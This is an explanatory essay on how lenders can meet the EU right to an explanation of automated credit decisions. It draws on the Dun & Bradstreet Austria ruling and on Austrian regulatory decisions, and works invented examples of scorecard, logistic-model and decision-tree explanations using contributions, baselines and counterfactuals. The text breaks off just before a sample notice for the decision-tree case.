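In paragraph 59 of the judgment, the Court says that a company does not meet its duty by merely communicating "a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm", or by describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

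This affects interpretable models too. Suppose a lender with a logistic model sends a refused applicant only the five numbers in its formula. The applicant would have to find out which input each number belongs to, in what units, how to convert the sum into a probability and where the cut-off lies. Such a bare formula should fail as an explanation. A lender with the four-input scorecard could argue, with some justification, that its formula is not "complex", but the explanation would still have to be intelligible. The safer course is to write the sum out in words with the applicant's own figures, which is easy to do for a simple model.

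When a decision tree reaches a decision after only two tests, a description of every step is short enough to serve as the concise explanation. If an ensemble of 300 trees made the decision, a printout of all 300 paths would be complete and accurate but too long to be an adequate explanation.

The Court also held that a system's complexity does not release a company from the duty to explain, and that the person must at least be able to understand which of their personal data the company used. A lender with an opaque model therefore has to give an explanation that is much shorter than the full calculation but still describes what the model did.

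The Court also cited the data protection authorities' guidance that companies need not always disclose the full algorithm. This weakens the case for requiring the formula, the expert's second item, but the Vienna court could still order the agency to disclose it as part of a clearer account.

### How different data would have changed the result

In paragraph 62, the Court of Justice suggested that, for profiling like CK's, the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the person "the extent to which a variation in the personal data" would have led to a different result. This is a set of counterfactuals, since "extent" suggests more than a single change that reverses the refusal.

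Our applicant scored 10 and needed 30. With one missed payment instead of two, the score would have been 25, still too low for the loan. With no missed payments, it would have been 40. With one missed payment and credit use of 60%, it would have been exactly 30, which is enough. An applicant who believes the lender recorded one of the missed payments in error can see from these scores that correcting the error alone would not be enough. The applicant could not see this if the lender mentioned only the case with no missed payments.

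The Court worded this paragraph cautiously. It said the Vienna court "could" reach this finding, "inter alia", so other kinds of explanation may also be adequate, and no court has to accept this one. The Court also called such information sufficiently *transparent and intelligible*, but these are requirements of form, and it did not expressly say that a list of changes always covers the procedure and principles applied.

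### Two readings for opaque models

The strict reading rests on the words "actually applied". Suppose a neural network refuses our applicant, and the lender explains the refusal with the coefficients of a local linear approximation such as LIME. The lender would be describing a calculation it did not use to decide. CK's case is similar, since the agency had described an equally weighted calculation and the Court required an explanation of the actual one. Rudin's objection also applies, since an approximation can reach the same refusal from different facts.

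However, the Court asked for the "procedure and principles" and rejected a description of every step. Any acceptable explanation, even of a long scorecard, must therefore leave something out, so an explanation of a neural network cannot be inadequate merely because it is incomplete. The Court did not discuss neural networks or post-hoc methods, and two words about a credit agency's contradictory letters are weak grounds for inferring a ban on them.

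The lenient reading is based on paragraph 62. A counterfactual that the lender has tested by rerunning the network is true of the model that made the decision. It also serves the Court's stated purpose for the right, because the applicant can use it to see which facts are worth disputing. But it describes the network's behavior at only a few points, so an applicant could fairly object that it lists outcomes without giving a principle behind them.

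The judgment lets companies leave things out of an explanation, but not misdescribe what they did. A lender with a neural network is therefore safest if it names the data used, outlines how the system turns them into a score, and reports the effects of several changes to the applicant's data that it has tested on the network itself. Its position is much weaker if it presents the output of an approximation as the reasons for the refusal without checking that output against the network. A lender with a scorecard does not need to know which reading of the judgment is right, because writing out the sum and working through a few changes satisfies both.

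The scorecard also makes the explanation easier to check. The Vienna court had worried that companies could give false information if nobody could verify it. The Court of Justice replied that people can verify their *personal data* under the general right of access, in the opening words of Article 15(1). It did not give them an express right to whatever they would need to test the explanation itself. Our applicant can at least recompute the score and compare it with the decision. Someone refused because of a neural network's output would need help from a court or from a data protection authority, which can obtain the necessary information.

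### When the lender claims a trade secret

Companies often respond to requests for the logic behind a score by claiming that it is a trade secret, as Dun & Bradstreet and SCHUFA both did. Under EU law, a trade secret is information that is not generally known in its field, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret.

The Court of Justice held that the company cannot decide for itself whether a trade secret outweighs the person's right to an explanation. If it believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data, it must give the information to the competent data protection authority or court. That body weighs the interests and may allow full or partial disclosure, but the balancing should not leave the person with no information.

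Austrian law generally excluded access that would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because the interests involved must be balanced case by case and a member state cannot fix the outcome in advance.

Lenders with simple models may have more reason to use this procedure than lenders with opaque ones. If our applicant learns that two missed payments lowered the score by 30 points, they also know the coefficient. If the scorecard has five unknown numbers, five applicants with suitably different data could recover the whole formula by comparing their inputs and scores. A few answers about a large neural network reveal almost nothing about its weights. An authority that took the lender's concern seriously could let the lender withhold the points and require it to disclose only the changes that would have reversed the refusal.

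### How the Austrian authority applied the judgment

Twelve days after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for credit agencies. It told the agencies to expect a high standard. A general description of scoring methods would probably not be enough, and the explanation had to concern the person's own case. Agencies could also say how different data would have changed the result. The authority said it would apply the judgment immediately and warned that it could impose fines.

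It applied that standard in September 2025 to KSV1870, an Austrian credit agency. In October 2023 a service company had applied to an energy supplier on a customer's behalf. Within a minute the supplier sent a welcome email, followed by a refusal on credit grounds. Its system had automatically retrieved the customer's "RiskIndicator" from the agency, a score on which higher values are worse. According to the complaint the value was 403, and a later letter from the supplier suggested that it automatically rejected anyone at 400 or above.

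KSV1870 gave the customer a list of variables and said that each could have a positive, negative or neutral effect. The Datenschutzbehörde (2025) held that this explained nothing, because no other effect is possible. For some variables KSV1870 had added the direction, for example that payment problems count against a person and property ownership counts in their favour, but the authority considered this obvious. The customer still could not judge whether the data were correct, prepare counterarguments or see how far different data would have changed the result. Because the value was apparently so close to the limit, even a small correction might have mattered. After the customer complained, KSV1870 reviewed the score manually and replaced it with a better one.

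The authority gave KSV1870 four weeks to provide an explanation that met these requirements:

- It must disclose the specific personal data used and the mathematical and statistical principles behind the score.
- It must make clear how important each input was and how it influenced the result.
- It must describe how the score could affect the conclusion, performance or termination of a contract.
- An average person must be able to understand it and access it easily.

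The energy supplier received the same order, although it had only bought the score. The authority accepted that the supplier needed automated checks because it received 6,000 to 10,000 applications a month, and found that it had not breached Article 22. But a lawful automated decision still requires an explanation, and the supplier had only referred the customer to the agency's list of variables. A lender that buys scores should therefore obtain enough information from the agency to explain its own refusals.

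These requirements go further than paragraph 62. Two or three tested changes would not show how important *each* input was, so a lender with an opaque model would have to vary every input or use a method that estimates each input's contribution. The scorecard gives these contributions directly, as +20, +5, −30 and −35. But the order carries less legal weight than the Court's judgment. The companies could appeal within four weeks, and a timely appeal would normally suspend the order. On 14 October 2025 the Datenschutzbehörde ordered another credit agency to make very similar disclosures, but that decision was not yet final when the authority's annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025*, appeared in March 2026.

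### Two rulings in June 2026

On 11 June 2026 Austria's Supreme Administrative Court decided two cases about credit agencies without settling how much of the logic an agency has to explain.

One of them, Ra 2026/04/0001, concerned the statistical parameters behind a score. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, a consumer argued that these parameters were his personal data because they were linked to his age and place of residence. The Federal Administrative Court agreed and ordered the agency to disclose them, but the Supreme Administrative Court set that ruling aside. It confirmed that a credit score, like any other probability assigned to an individual, is personal data whether or not it is accurate. But it held that general macroeconomic values do not become personal data merely because an agency uses them to calculate someone's score, since the same value may apply to many people.

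If our lender added the regional unemployment rate to its scorecard, the applicant could not obtain that rate through the general right of access to personal data, because the rate, unlike the applicant's score, is not personal data. The lender might still have to disclose the rate as part of the "logic involved". The Supreme Administrative Court expressly left that question open because it was the subject of parallel proceedings.

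There is a good argument that the lender would at least have to mention regional unemployment. If the applicant lost 12 points because of it, an explanation that left this out would not describe the procedure actually applied. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice also observed that "logic" can cover the use of "personal data and other data". A lender could answer that the Court's final wording refers only to the use of personal data. Even if the applicant is right, the lender might only have to name the unemployment rate and its effect, not give the exact statistical values behind it.

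The other ruling, Ra 2026/04/0002, concerned who can ask for the logic. A mail-order company had looked up a man's score in 2019, and he asked the credit agency for information two years later. The Federal Administrative Court found in his favour because such companies can refuse to let people pay by invoice or in instalments based on a score. The Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) annulled the judgment because the mere possibility of a refusal was not enough. The lower court had not established that anyone had made a particular decision about this man, that the score had significantly influenced it, or that it had significantly affected him. Because the case failed at this stage, the judges did not consider what an adequate explanation would have contained.

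People in Austria who want an explanation from a credit agency should therefore keep evidence of the refusal and of the score's part in it. In the KSV1870 case, the refusal came one minute after the application, which helped to show that no human had been involved. The German regional court LG Bayreuth takes an approach more favourable to applicants in *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025). If a company pays for an agency's scores, the court presumes that the score significantly influenced the company's decision unless there is evidence to the contrary.

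The Court of Justice may soon say more about when scoring counts as an automated decision. In August 2025, Austria's Supreme Court referred several questions about Article 22 to the Court in a dispute over a mail-order company's scoring and profiling. Austria's data protection authority listed the case, C-568/25, as pending in its annual report.

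## How to explain a decision from a linear or logistic model

Austria's data protection authority told KSV1870 to show how important each input was and how it influenced the result. A lender with a linear or logistic model can calculate both from the model's coefficients. The lender also has to choose whom to compare the applicant with, and that choice can change which reason ranks first.

Suppose the lender now uses a logistic model with these invented coefficients:

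z = −2.0 + 0.8 × missed payments + 2.0 × share of limit used − 0.5 × income in thousands − 0.1 × years at address

For our applicant, who has two missed payments, 70% of the limit in use, €2,000 a month and one year at the address,

z = −2.0 + 1.6 + 1.4 − 1.0 − 0.1 = −0.1.

The estimated probability of default is 1 / (1 + e^0.1), or 47.5%. The lender refuses anyone at 20% or more, which corresponds to a z of −1.386 or more, so the applicant's z of −0.1 is 1.286 over the limit. A high z counts against the applicant, unlike a high score on the earlier scorecard, which counted in their favour.

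### What one missed payment does to the result

The odds of default are the probability that a borrower defaults divided by the probability that they don't. If the probability of default is 47.5%, the odds are 0.475 / 0.525, or about 0.90. The sum z is the natural logarithm of these odds, called the log-odds. One more missed payment adds 0.8 to z, which multiplies the odds by e^0.8, or about 2.23, whatever the applicant's other facts are.

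A third missed payment would raise our applicant's probability of default from 47.5% to 66.8%, or 19 percentage points, but one more missed payment would raise the probability for someone at 5.7% to only 11.9%. A lender that writes "each missed payment adds 19 percentage points" is therefore wrong about most people, and "each missed payment makes default 2.23 times as likely" is wrong about both of these applicants.

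The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says regression models are easy to explain partly because they are linear: a change in an input moves the result at a constant rate (ICO's *Task 3*). In a logistic model, only the log-odds move at a constant rate, so the lender should compare the reasons for its decision on that scale and convert the log-odds to a probability at the end.

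### Contributions depend on the baseline

A contribution is the amount by which one input moves a person's score away from a chosen baseline. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, a paper from the US bank Wells Fargo, derive it by subtracting the baseline's log-odds from the applicant's. The starting value of −2.0 appears in both sums and cancels. Each input then leaves one term:

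contribution = coefficient × (applicant's value − baseline value)

Suppose the lender's average applicant has 0.5 missed payments, uses 40% of the limit, earns €3,000 and has lived at their address for five years. Our applicant's missed payments contribute 0.8 × (2 − 0.5) = 1.2. Income contributes −0.5 × (2 − 3) = 0.5, which is positive because a below-average income raises the risk. The four contributions add up to 2.7, exactly the difference between the average applicant's z of −2.8 and our applicant's −0.1.

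The next table adds two baselines. The first uses the best values on the lender's scale: no missed payments, no credit in use, €5,000 a month and 20 years at the address. The second is the average of people who only just passed, which I set at one missed payment, 50% of the credit limit in use, €2,000 a month and three years at the address.

| Input | Against the average applicant | Against the best values | Against people who just passed |
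|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Share of limit used | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Income | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Years at address | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| Total | 2.7 | 6.4 | 1.4 |

The applicant, the model and the refusal are the same in all three columns, but the reasons depend on the comparison. Length of residence is the least important reason when the comparison is with the average applicant and the most important when it is with the best values. Income is not a reason when the comparison is with people who just passed, because they earn no more than our applicant.

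Even without an explicit baseline, the raw terms of the sum (+1.6, +1.4, −1.0 and −0.1) compare the applicant with an imaginary person who has no missed payments, no credit in use, no income and no time at the address. An income of €2,000 counts in the applicant's favour in that comparison. The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show that this income is €1,000 below average.

In a linear or logistic model, changing the baseline adds the same amount to an input's contribution for every applicant. Moving the baseline from the average to the best values adds 0.4 for missed payments and 1.5 for years at the address. A lender that uses the best values will therefore give years at the address as a reason too often across its refusals, because its scale for that input runs to 20 years and few applicants come close to that.

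The lender should also rank contributions in log-odds before converting them to probabilities, because a feature's contribution to the probability depends on the order in which the features are changed. Going from the average applicant to ours raises the probability from 5.7% to 47.5%. Missed payments account for 11 percentage points of that rise if the lender changes them first and 26 if it changes them last, but their contribution in log-odds is 1.2 either way.

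### Which baselines US lenders may use

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) limits how US lenders select the reasons they give for a decision in its official commentary on Regulation B. Under *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender may name the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average, either for applicants "at or slightly above the minimum passing score" or for all applicants. Any other method is acceptable if its results are "substantially similar" to those of either one. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that a 2026 change to Regulation B left the notification rules in place.

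The first and third columns of the table follow these two methods and agree on the two leading reasons for our applicant, missed payments and credit use. The best values do not appear in the commentary, so a lender that prefers them has to show that they give similar results. Here the results differ, because using the best values ranks residence first and credit use last. A lender could test its method by ranking the reasons for a sample of refusals, such as its last thousand, under both baselines and counting how often the notices would differ.

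If the lender lists four reasons and the model has four inputs, using the best values as the baseline gives the same reasons as using the overall average, but in a different order. If the model has 15 inputs, the choice of baseline determines which four reasons the applicant receives.

Nair and colleagues report that baseline values at or near the maximum are common, but they consider a percentile such as the median more reasonable. Their illustration uses the 75th percentile of each input. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a baseline close to the pass mark. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, so it should show the applicant where they fell short of qualifying. I find this persuasive for a refusal. The third column shows the drawback: low income disappears from the reasons because most people near the pass mark also have low incomes.

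Even "people who just passed" can mean different groups. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) used simulated credit records to compare each refused applicant with 50 people who had just passed. Choosing the 50 most similar to the applicant, instead of a random 50, changed the leading reason for 32% of refusals. Replacing the fitted model with the true risk formula behind the simulation changed it for about 7%. The model was an ensemble of trees, but the choice of comparison group can change the ranking of reasons in a logistic model in the same way.

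One refused applicant, chosen as an extreme case, had an account at least 90 days past due and used 53% of their credit limit. The random group also used 53% on average, so compared with that group, revolving credit (card balances and limits) contributed almost nothing, while late payments contributed 1.87. Everyone in the similar group had paid late at some point, but they used only 27% of their limits. Compared with this group, revolving credit contributed 1.14 and late payments 0.61.

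Both rankings describe the refusal correctly, each relative to its own baseline. A lender that could choose the baseline after seeing the result could therefore often choose the reason too. It should fix one baseline in advance, apply it to everyone and name it in the explanation.

### The same model as a points table

Log-odds mean nothing to most applicants, but a lender can turn them into points. Multiplying every term of the model above by −10 gives a starting score of 20 and these rules:

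- minus 8 for each missed payment;
- minus 2 for each 10 percentage points of the limit in use;
- plus 5 for each €1,000 of monthly income;
- plus 1 for each year at the address.

Our applicant scores 20 − 16 − 14 + 10 + 1 = 1. The pass mark is 13.86, so a whole-number score must be at least 14. The points table is the same model on another scale, so it produces the same refusals. The points are whole numbers because I chose the coefficients that way. A real lender usually has to round them, and must then use the rounded table to make its decisions too. Otherwise the explanation describes a slightly different model from the one used to refuse the loan.

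Reasons can also be ranked using points. The average applicant gets −4 for missed payments, −8 for credit use, +15 for income and +5 for residence. Our applicant gets −16, −14, +10 and +1, which are 12, 6, 5 and 4 points below average. These differences are the earlier contributions multiplied by ten.

Before applying coefficients, conventional credit scorecards sort each input into categories and give each category a weight of evidence, which measures how much more common the category is among past defaulters than among other borrowers (Sudjianto and Burakov). Suppose 30% of defaulters and 10% of other borrowers used more than 60% of their credit limit. The weight of evidence for that category is the natural logarithm of 30/10, or 1.10. If the coefficient is 0.8, being in the category adds 0.88 to a borrower's log-odds of default, whether they used 61% or 99% of their limit.

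The lender can still read the contribution directly from the table, but it has to translate the weight of evidence back into the fact it represents. It should say "you use more than 60% of your limit", which is clear and accurate, rather than "your weight of evidence was 1.10", which means nothing to the applicant. For the baseline, the lender should average the points that people received, because the points for an average person's category may differ from that average.

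Nair and colleagues object to categories altogether because two people on either side of a boundary can be almost identical and still get different scores. They see no way to justify such a rule to an applicant. Their objection confuses describing a rule with justifying it. "We deduct points above 60%" is easy to understand, and every lender with a pass mark treats some nearly identical people differently. But an applicant at 61% has good reason to ask why the boundary is at 60%.

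### Exact counterfactuals

The applicant's score is 1.286 over the cutoff. Dividing this by an input's coefficient gives, without a search, the exact change in that input alone that would have brought the score to the cutoff. For credit use, the change is 1.286 / 2.0, or about 64 percentage points, so the applicant would have needed to use less than 5.7% of their credit limit.

| Facts that differ from the application | z | Probability of default | Result |
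|---|---|---|---|
| One missed payment | −0.9 | 28.9% | Refused |
| No missed payments | −1.7 | 15.4% | Approved |
| 5% of the limit in use | −1.4 | 19.8% | Approved |
| €4,600 monthly income | −1.4 | 19.8% | Approved |
| 14 years at the address | −1.4 | 19.8% | Approved |
| One missed payment and 45% of the limit in use | −1.4 | 19.8% | Approved |

As with the earlier scorecard, removing one missed payment is not enough by itself, but it makes the last row possible.

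Some of these changes are of little practical use. The applicant cannot add 13 years at the address, and the ICO asks organisations that rely on counterfactuals whether their model includes features that people can change. Applicants cannot undo missed payments either, but this lender stops counting each one after 24 months. The formula does not include that time limit, and an applicant would probably rather know about it than about any coefficient.

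### A notice the applicant can use

Since the Court of Justice has held that a formula alone is not an adequate explanation, the lender has to put these results into words. A full explanation for our applicant could read:

> We refused your loan because our scoring system put the risk of default at 47.5%. We refuse applications at 20% or more.
>
> The system used four facts, all of which raised your risk compared with our average applicant. They are, with the largest effect first:
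>
> 1. You missed two payments in the past 24 months. On average, our applicants have missed 0.5.
> 2. You use 70% of your credit limit. The average is 40%. This had half the effect of the missed payments.
> 3. Your income is €2,000 a month. The average is €3,000.
> 4. You have lived at your address for one year. The average is five. This had a slightly smaller effect than your income.
>
> With no missed payments, your risk would have been 15.4% and we would have approved the loan. With one, it would have been 28.9% and we would still have refused. With one missed payment and 45% of your limit in use, we would have approved it.
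>
> A missed payment stops counting after 24 months. If any of these facts is wrong, please tell us and we will recalculate your risk.

Every number in this notice comes from the model's calculation or the chosen baseline, and the lender can check each one by rerunning the formula. The notice describes the relative size of the effects ("half the effect", because 0.6 is half of 1.2) without mentioning log-odds. To show how the facts combine, the lender can add the points table, with the applicant's score of 1 and the 14 points they needed.

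A US notice could just list the four factors, but the applicant could not tell from it that correcting a single missed payment would leave the decision unchanged.

### Problems that leave the arithmetic intact

Three well-known weaknesses of coefficients can make an explanation mislead people about what the numbers mean, even when it describes the calculation correctly.

**Correlated inputs.** Suppose the lender records credit use twice, once for cards and once for all accounts with a credit limit, and the two figures are nearly always equal. The original coefficient of 2.0 can then split between them in many ways with almost no effect on anyone's score. One training run might produce 1.0 and 1.0, and another, on slightly different records, 5.0 and −3.0. The applicant is at 70% on both measures, and the average is 40%, so the two measures together contribute 0.6 in either model. In the first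 model, each contributes 0.3, and both rank below residence. In the second, card use contributes 1.5 and becomes the leading reason, while use across all accounts contributes −0.9 and seems to help the applicant.

A coefficient's sign can reverse even when data are plentiful. *The Price of Interpretability* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of estimating a child's age from height and weight, which are strongly correlated. The best formula is 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight, in standardised units. Older children are heavier, but weight has a negative coefficient because the formula already includes height, and a child who is heavy for their height is probably younger than their height alone suggests. Someone who read the weight coefficient by itself would wrongly conclude that heavier children are younger. Without the height term, the formula predicts age worse than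 one with no inputs.

Each of these formulas accurately describes its own calculation, but a list of reasons that changes with every retraining is of little use to an applicant. The best remedy is to drop one of the duplicate inputs before training. A lender can also require a coefficient to have the expected sign. If it needs both inputs, it can add their contributions and report the total as one reason.

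Grouping can change the ranking. In an example from Nair and colleagues, three measures of late payment contributed 1.85, 0.98 and 1.71 to a simulated applicant's refusal, and the age of the credit record contributed 1.57. Listed separately, these look like four problems of similar size, but late payments together accounted for about three quarters of the difference from the baseline. The model was a neural network, so the joint figure had to be calculated separately. The group still needs a specific name. Sudjianto and Burakov warn that a contribution from "revolving credit" does not show whether the balance was too high or the limit too low.

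A **suppressor variable** is an input that has no relationship with the outcome but improves the prediction by removing noise from another input. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example with two measurements of brain activity. The first contains the signal of interest plus a disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and the second contains only the disturbance. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal perfectly, so the best linear model gives them weights of equal size, 1 and −1, although the second contains no signal. In another of their examples, the best classifier gives the uninformative measurement twice the weight of the informative one.

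The same thing could happen in lending. Suppose a card statement shows a customer's total balance, made up of old debt carried over from earlier months and new spending. Suppose also that only the old debt predicts default, and that spending by itself is unrelated to default. A model with the inputs "balance" and "monthly spending" will subtract spending from the balance, with coefficients of, say, 1.0 and −1.0 per €1,000. An applicant has a balance of €2,000 and spending of €200, while the averages are €1,500 and €900. The balance contributes 0.5 and the low spending contributes 0.7, so the leading reason for refusal is that the applicant spends too little.

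This explanation describes the calculation exactly, because the applicant would have scored better with higher spending and the same balance. But it doesn't show that people who spend little are bad risks. The applicant's old debt counted against them, because it was €1,800 and the average is €600. If the lender calculates old debt first and uses it as a single input, its contribution is 1.2 and the reason makes sense.

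Some researchers treat suppressors as an argument against interpretable models in general. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) concludes that such examples refute the common view that linear models are easy to interpret. In *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), Haufe, Wilming and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret simple models or post-hoc explanations without knowing how the inputs in the training data are related. They give the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model gives age a weight to correct for this.

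They are right about conclusions about the world, such as whether age matters for the disease or whether spending matters for default. A duty to explain a decision mostly concerns the narrower question of which facts entered the calculation and how they affected the result. The spending figure did enter it, and a US lender that left it out because of its odd role would risk omitting a factor it had scored. So even with suppressors, a linear model's calculation is still easier to explain than an opaque model's. But suppressors do weaken any claim that the coefficients show who is a good borrower, which an applicant may need to know to challenge the rule itself.

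A known correction shows why the two questions need separate answers. Haufe and colleagues convert a linear model's weights into a pattern that shows how strongly each input varies with the signal. In the card example, this pattern would be zero for spending. That is the right answer for a researcher who wants to know what predicts default, but it would be a false explanation of the refusal, because spending moved this applicant's score by 0.7.

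A model's coefficients do not establish what causes default. The lender can truthfully say that it would have approved the applicant if they had been using 5% of their credit limit, but it cannot infer from its model that paying off the cards would make the applicant less likely to default. Haufe and colleagues point out that counterfactuals in general identify changes that affect the model's output, and that these changes may not affect the real outcome. For example, treating a symptom may improve a patient's score on a diagnostic model without curing the disease. The notice above therefore says "we would have approved the loan" and gives no advice on becoming a safer borrower.

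A counterfactual also assumes that all the other inputs stay the same, but they may change. According to the table, an income of €4,600 would have secured the loan. If the applicant finds a job at that salary in another city and moves there, the years at the address fall from one to zero, z rises from −1.4 to −1.3, and the probability of default becomes 21.4%. The lender would refuse again, although its earlier statement was correct. It can avoid raising false hopes by saying that the figure assumes everything else stays the same, and that its model or limit may change before the applicant reapplies.

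### Problems that damage the account itself

Two other features of a linear model can prevent the reader from following part of the calculation.

Lenders often build new inputs from the original facts. A simple ratio, such as balance divided by limit, doesn't make a decision harder to explain if the notice names it, but an input produced by another model can. If a neural network turns a year of bank transactions into a "stability index" and a logistic model multiplies that index by 0.9, the index's contribution can be calculated exactly, but how the transactions produced the index stays opaque. Many neural networks used for classification end in a logistic model like this. The ICO notes that some banks and insurers use opaque models to develop inputs for their interpretable ones. It tells organisations to justify such inputs and record what attribute each one represents. That record helps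 the lender name the reason for a decision, but it doesn't explain how the applicant's transactions led to the index.

Products of two inputs cause a subtler problem. Suppose the lender adds 0.5 × missed payments × share of limit used to its model, because missed payments are more worrying when someone has little credit left. The term is 0.7 for our applicant and 0.1 for the average one, and the difference of 0.6 belongs to both inputs together. Nair and colleagues divide it by measuring the effect of changing each input before the other and after it, then averaging the two results. This is the simplest case of the Shapley method, and it assigns 0.41 to missed payments and 0.19 to credit use. The division is reasonable, but it is a convention the lender has added and isn't part of the model's calculation.

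The convention of dividing a joint effect equally between factors can produce an unhelpful notice. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high credit use together raise the log-odds by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5, each independently. Dividing the joint effect equally assigns 2 to credit history and 2 to credit use, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and enquiries. Correcting the credit-use figure alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either named factor. If that figure were wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

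They also show that ranking each factor by the effect of correcting it alone does not always work. If a penalty applies when *either* of two facts is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one changes nothing, so the notice would list neither. A lender can avoid both mistakes by reporting the joint term as a single reason, such as "a short credit history combined with high credit use".

Even with 270 inputs, the contributions in a linear model add up exactly. Suppose each input contributes 0.01 to an applicant's difference of 2.7 from the average applicant. Any four inputs then account for about 1.5% of that difference. A notice listing four would be accurate but leave out nearly the whole explanation, and a notice listing all 270 would be too long for anyone to use.

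If the inputs measure a few recognisable things, the lender can still explain the decision by adding up contributions by group. For example, if 90 of the 270 inputs describe late payments, the lender can report one contribution of 0.9 for "late payments" and keep the detail for anyone who asks. If the inputs are 270 unrelated facts, from the time of day of the application to the type of phone, the lender cannot give a short, honest list of reasons, even though the model is linear and every coefficient is known.

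## How to explain a decision from a shallow decision tree

With a linear model, the order of the reasons depends on whom the lender compares the applicant with. A decision tree needs no comparison group, because each test has a definite answer for each applicant. But a decision path can include a test that made no difference, and it can leave out facts that would have led to a refusal anyway. Both happen to our applicant in this invented tree:

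- No missed payment in the past 24 months
  - Income under €2,500: refuse
  - Income of €2,500 or more: approve
- At least one missed payment in the past 24 months
  - Income under €2,500: refuse
  - Income of €2,500 or more
    - More than 50% of the credit limit in use: refuse
    - 50% or less in use: approve

### A test that made no difference

Our applicant has missed two payments and earns €2,000, so the decision path runs from a missed payment to income under €2,500 to refusal. The lender never tested credit use or length of residence.

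If the lender copies this path into a letter, it will say that it refused the loan because of a missed payment and an income under €2,500. That describes the calculation correctly, but the applicant will probably conclude, wrongly, that a clean payment record would have helped. Someone with the same income and no missed payments would go down the other branch, face the same income test and also be refused.

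The missed-payment test is therefore redundant on this path. Low income is a sufficient reason for the refusal, meaning that the tree refuses every applicant with low income, whatever the other facts are. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) defines this formally. If T(x) is the tree's result for applicant x, a set of x's facts is a sufficient reason when T(z) = T(x) for every possible applicant z who shares those facts. The useful sufficient reasons are minimal, meaning that dropping any fact would break this guarantee. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (Darwiche and Ji, 2022) notes that minimal sufficient reasons are also called "PI-explanations" or "abductive explanations" in the technical literature.

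*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) describes a simple way to remove redundant tests from an explanation. The lender takes the tests on the path one at a time, lets the tested fact take any value, and checks whether the tree could then reach a different result. If it couldn't, the lender drops the test. In this tree, both paths to approval require an income of at least €2,500, so an applicant who earns €2,000 would be refused whatever their payment record, and the lender drops the test for missed payments. If the lender then lets income vary as well, approval becomes possible, so the income test stays in the explanation.

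The lender should do this with the applicant's actual figures. A training program chooses the cut-off on each branch separately, so a real tree might set the income limit at €2,500 for people with missed payments and €2,100 for everyone else. Our applicant's income is below both limits, so the missed payments are still redundant. But an applicant with missed payments and an income of €2,300 would be refused, and would have received the loan with a clean record, so the missed payments are a real reason for that refusal.

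### Why the applicant needs two changes

An income of €2,500 a month would not have been enough, because the next test on that branch is credit use, and the applicant uses 70% of the limit. If the lender gives low income as the only reason, the applicant may assume that the higher income would have been enough.

| Facts that differ from the application | Result |
|---|---|
| No missed payments | Refused |
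| €2,500 monthly income | Refused |
| 50% of the limit in use | Refused |
| No missed payments and 50% of the limit in use | Refused |
| €2,500 monthly income and no missed payments | Approved |
| €2,500 monthly income and 50% of the limit in use | Approved |

The lender can find the last two rows without trying every combination. Following Izza and colleagues, it compares the applicant with each approving path and lists the facts that conflict with that path. One approving path conflicts with the applicant's payment record and income, and the other with income and credit use. If one list contained everything in another, the lender would drop the longer one. A tree gives at most one list for each approving path, and the cut-offs on that path show how much each listed fact has to change.

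Both pairs of changes require another €500 a month. One also requires the applicant to reduce their use of the limit by 20 percentage points, and the other requires waiting until both missed payments are more than 24 months old. The lender cannot know which is easier for the applicant, so it should give both. If a larger tree produces a dozen lists of changes, the lender can start with the shortest ones that the applicant can act on.

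The earlier logistic model would have approved this applicant if they had missed no payments, because a clean record could make up for a low income. The tree rejects any applicant with an income under €2,500, regardless of their other details. Going from two missed payments to one doesn't help either, because the tree tests for *any* missed payment.

The comparison has to use the applicant's complete record. Much of the work by Izza and colleagues concerns "path explanations", which leave out every fact that the path did not test. These are useful to someone studying the tree in general, but for our applicant, a path explanation would remove credit use from the second list and wrongly leave income as the only change needed.

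The same problem affects sufficient reasons. Our applicant has a second one, a missed payment combined with more than 50% of the limit in use, and the path does not include both conditions. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva gave an example of such a reason in *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020), but their later paper sets these reasons aside because they offer little insight into the path. Yet this may be the most useful reason for the applicant to know, because if only their income rose, the lender would still refuse their next application on these grounds. There can be too many sufficient reasons to list. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows that even a shallow tree can give one case a very large number, some with little in common.

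The lender can check its reasons against its list of changes. Every sufficient reason must include at least one fact from every successful set of changes. Otherwise the applicant could make those changes, get the loan, and still have all the facts that supposedly guaranteed a refusal. In this example, "low income" appears in both pairs of changes, and "missed payment and high credit use" has one fact in each pair.

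### From the path to the notice

The procedure for any small tree has four steps:

1. Read the decision path, using the version of the tree that made the decision.
2. Remove the redundant tests.
3. Compare the applicant's complete record with every approving path to find the nearest changes.
4. Write the notice in the applicant's own figures.

For our applicant, the result could read:

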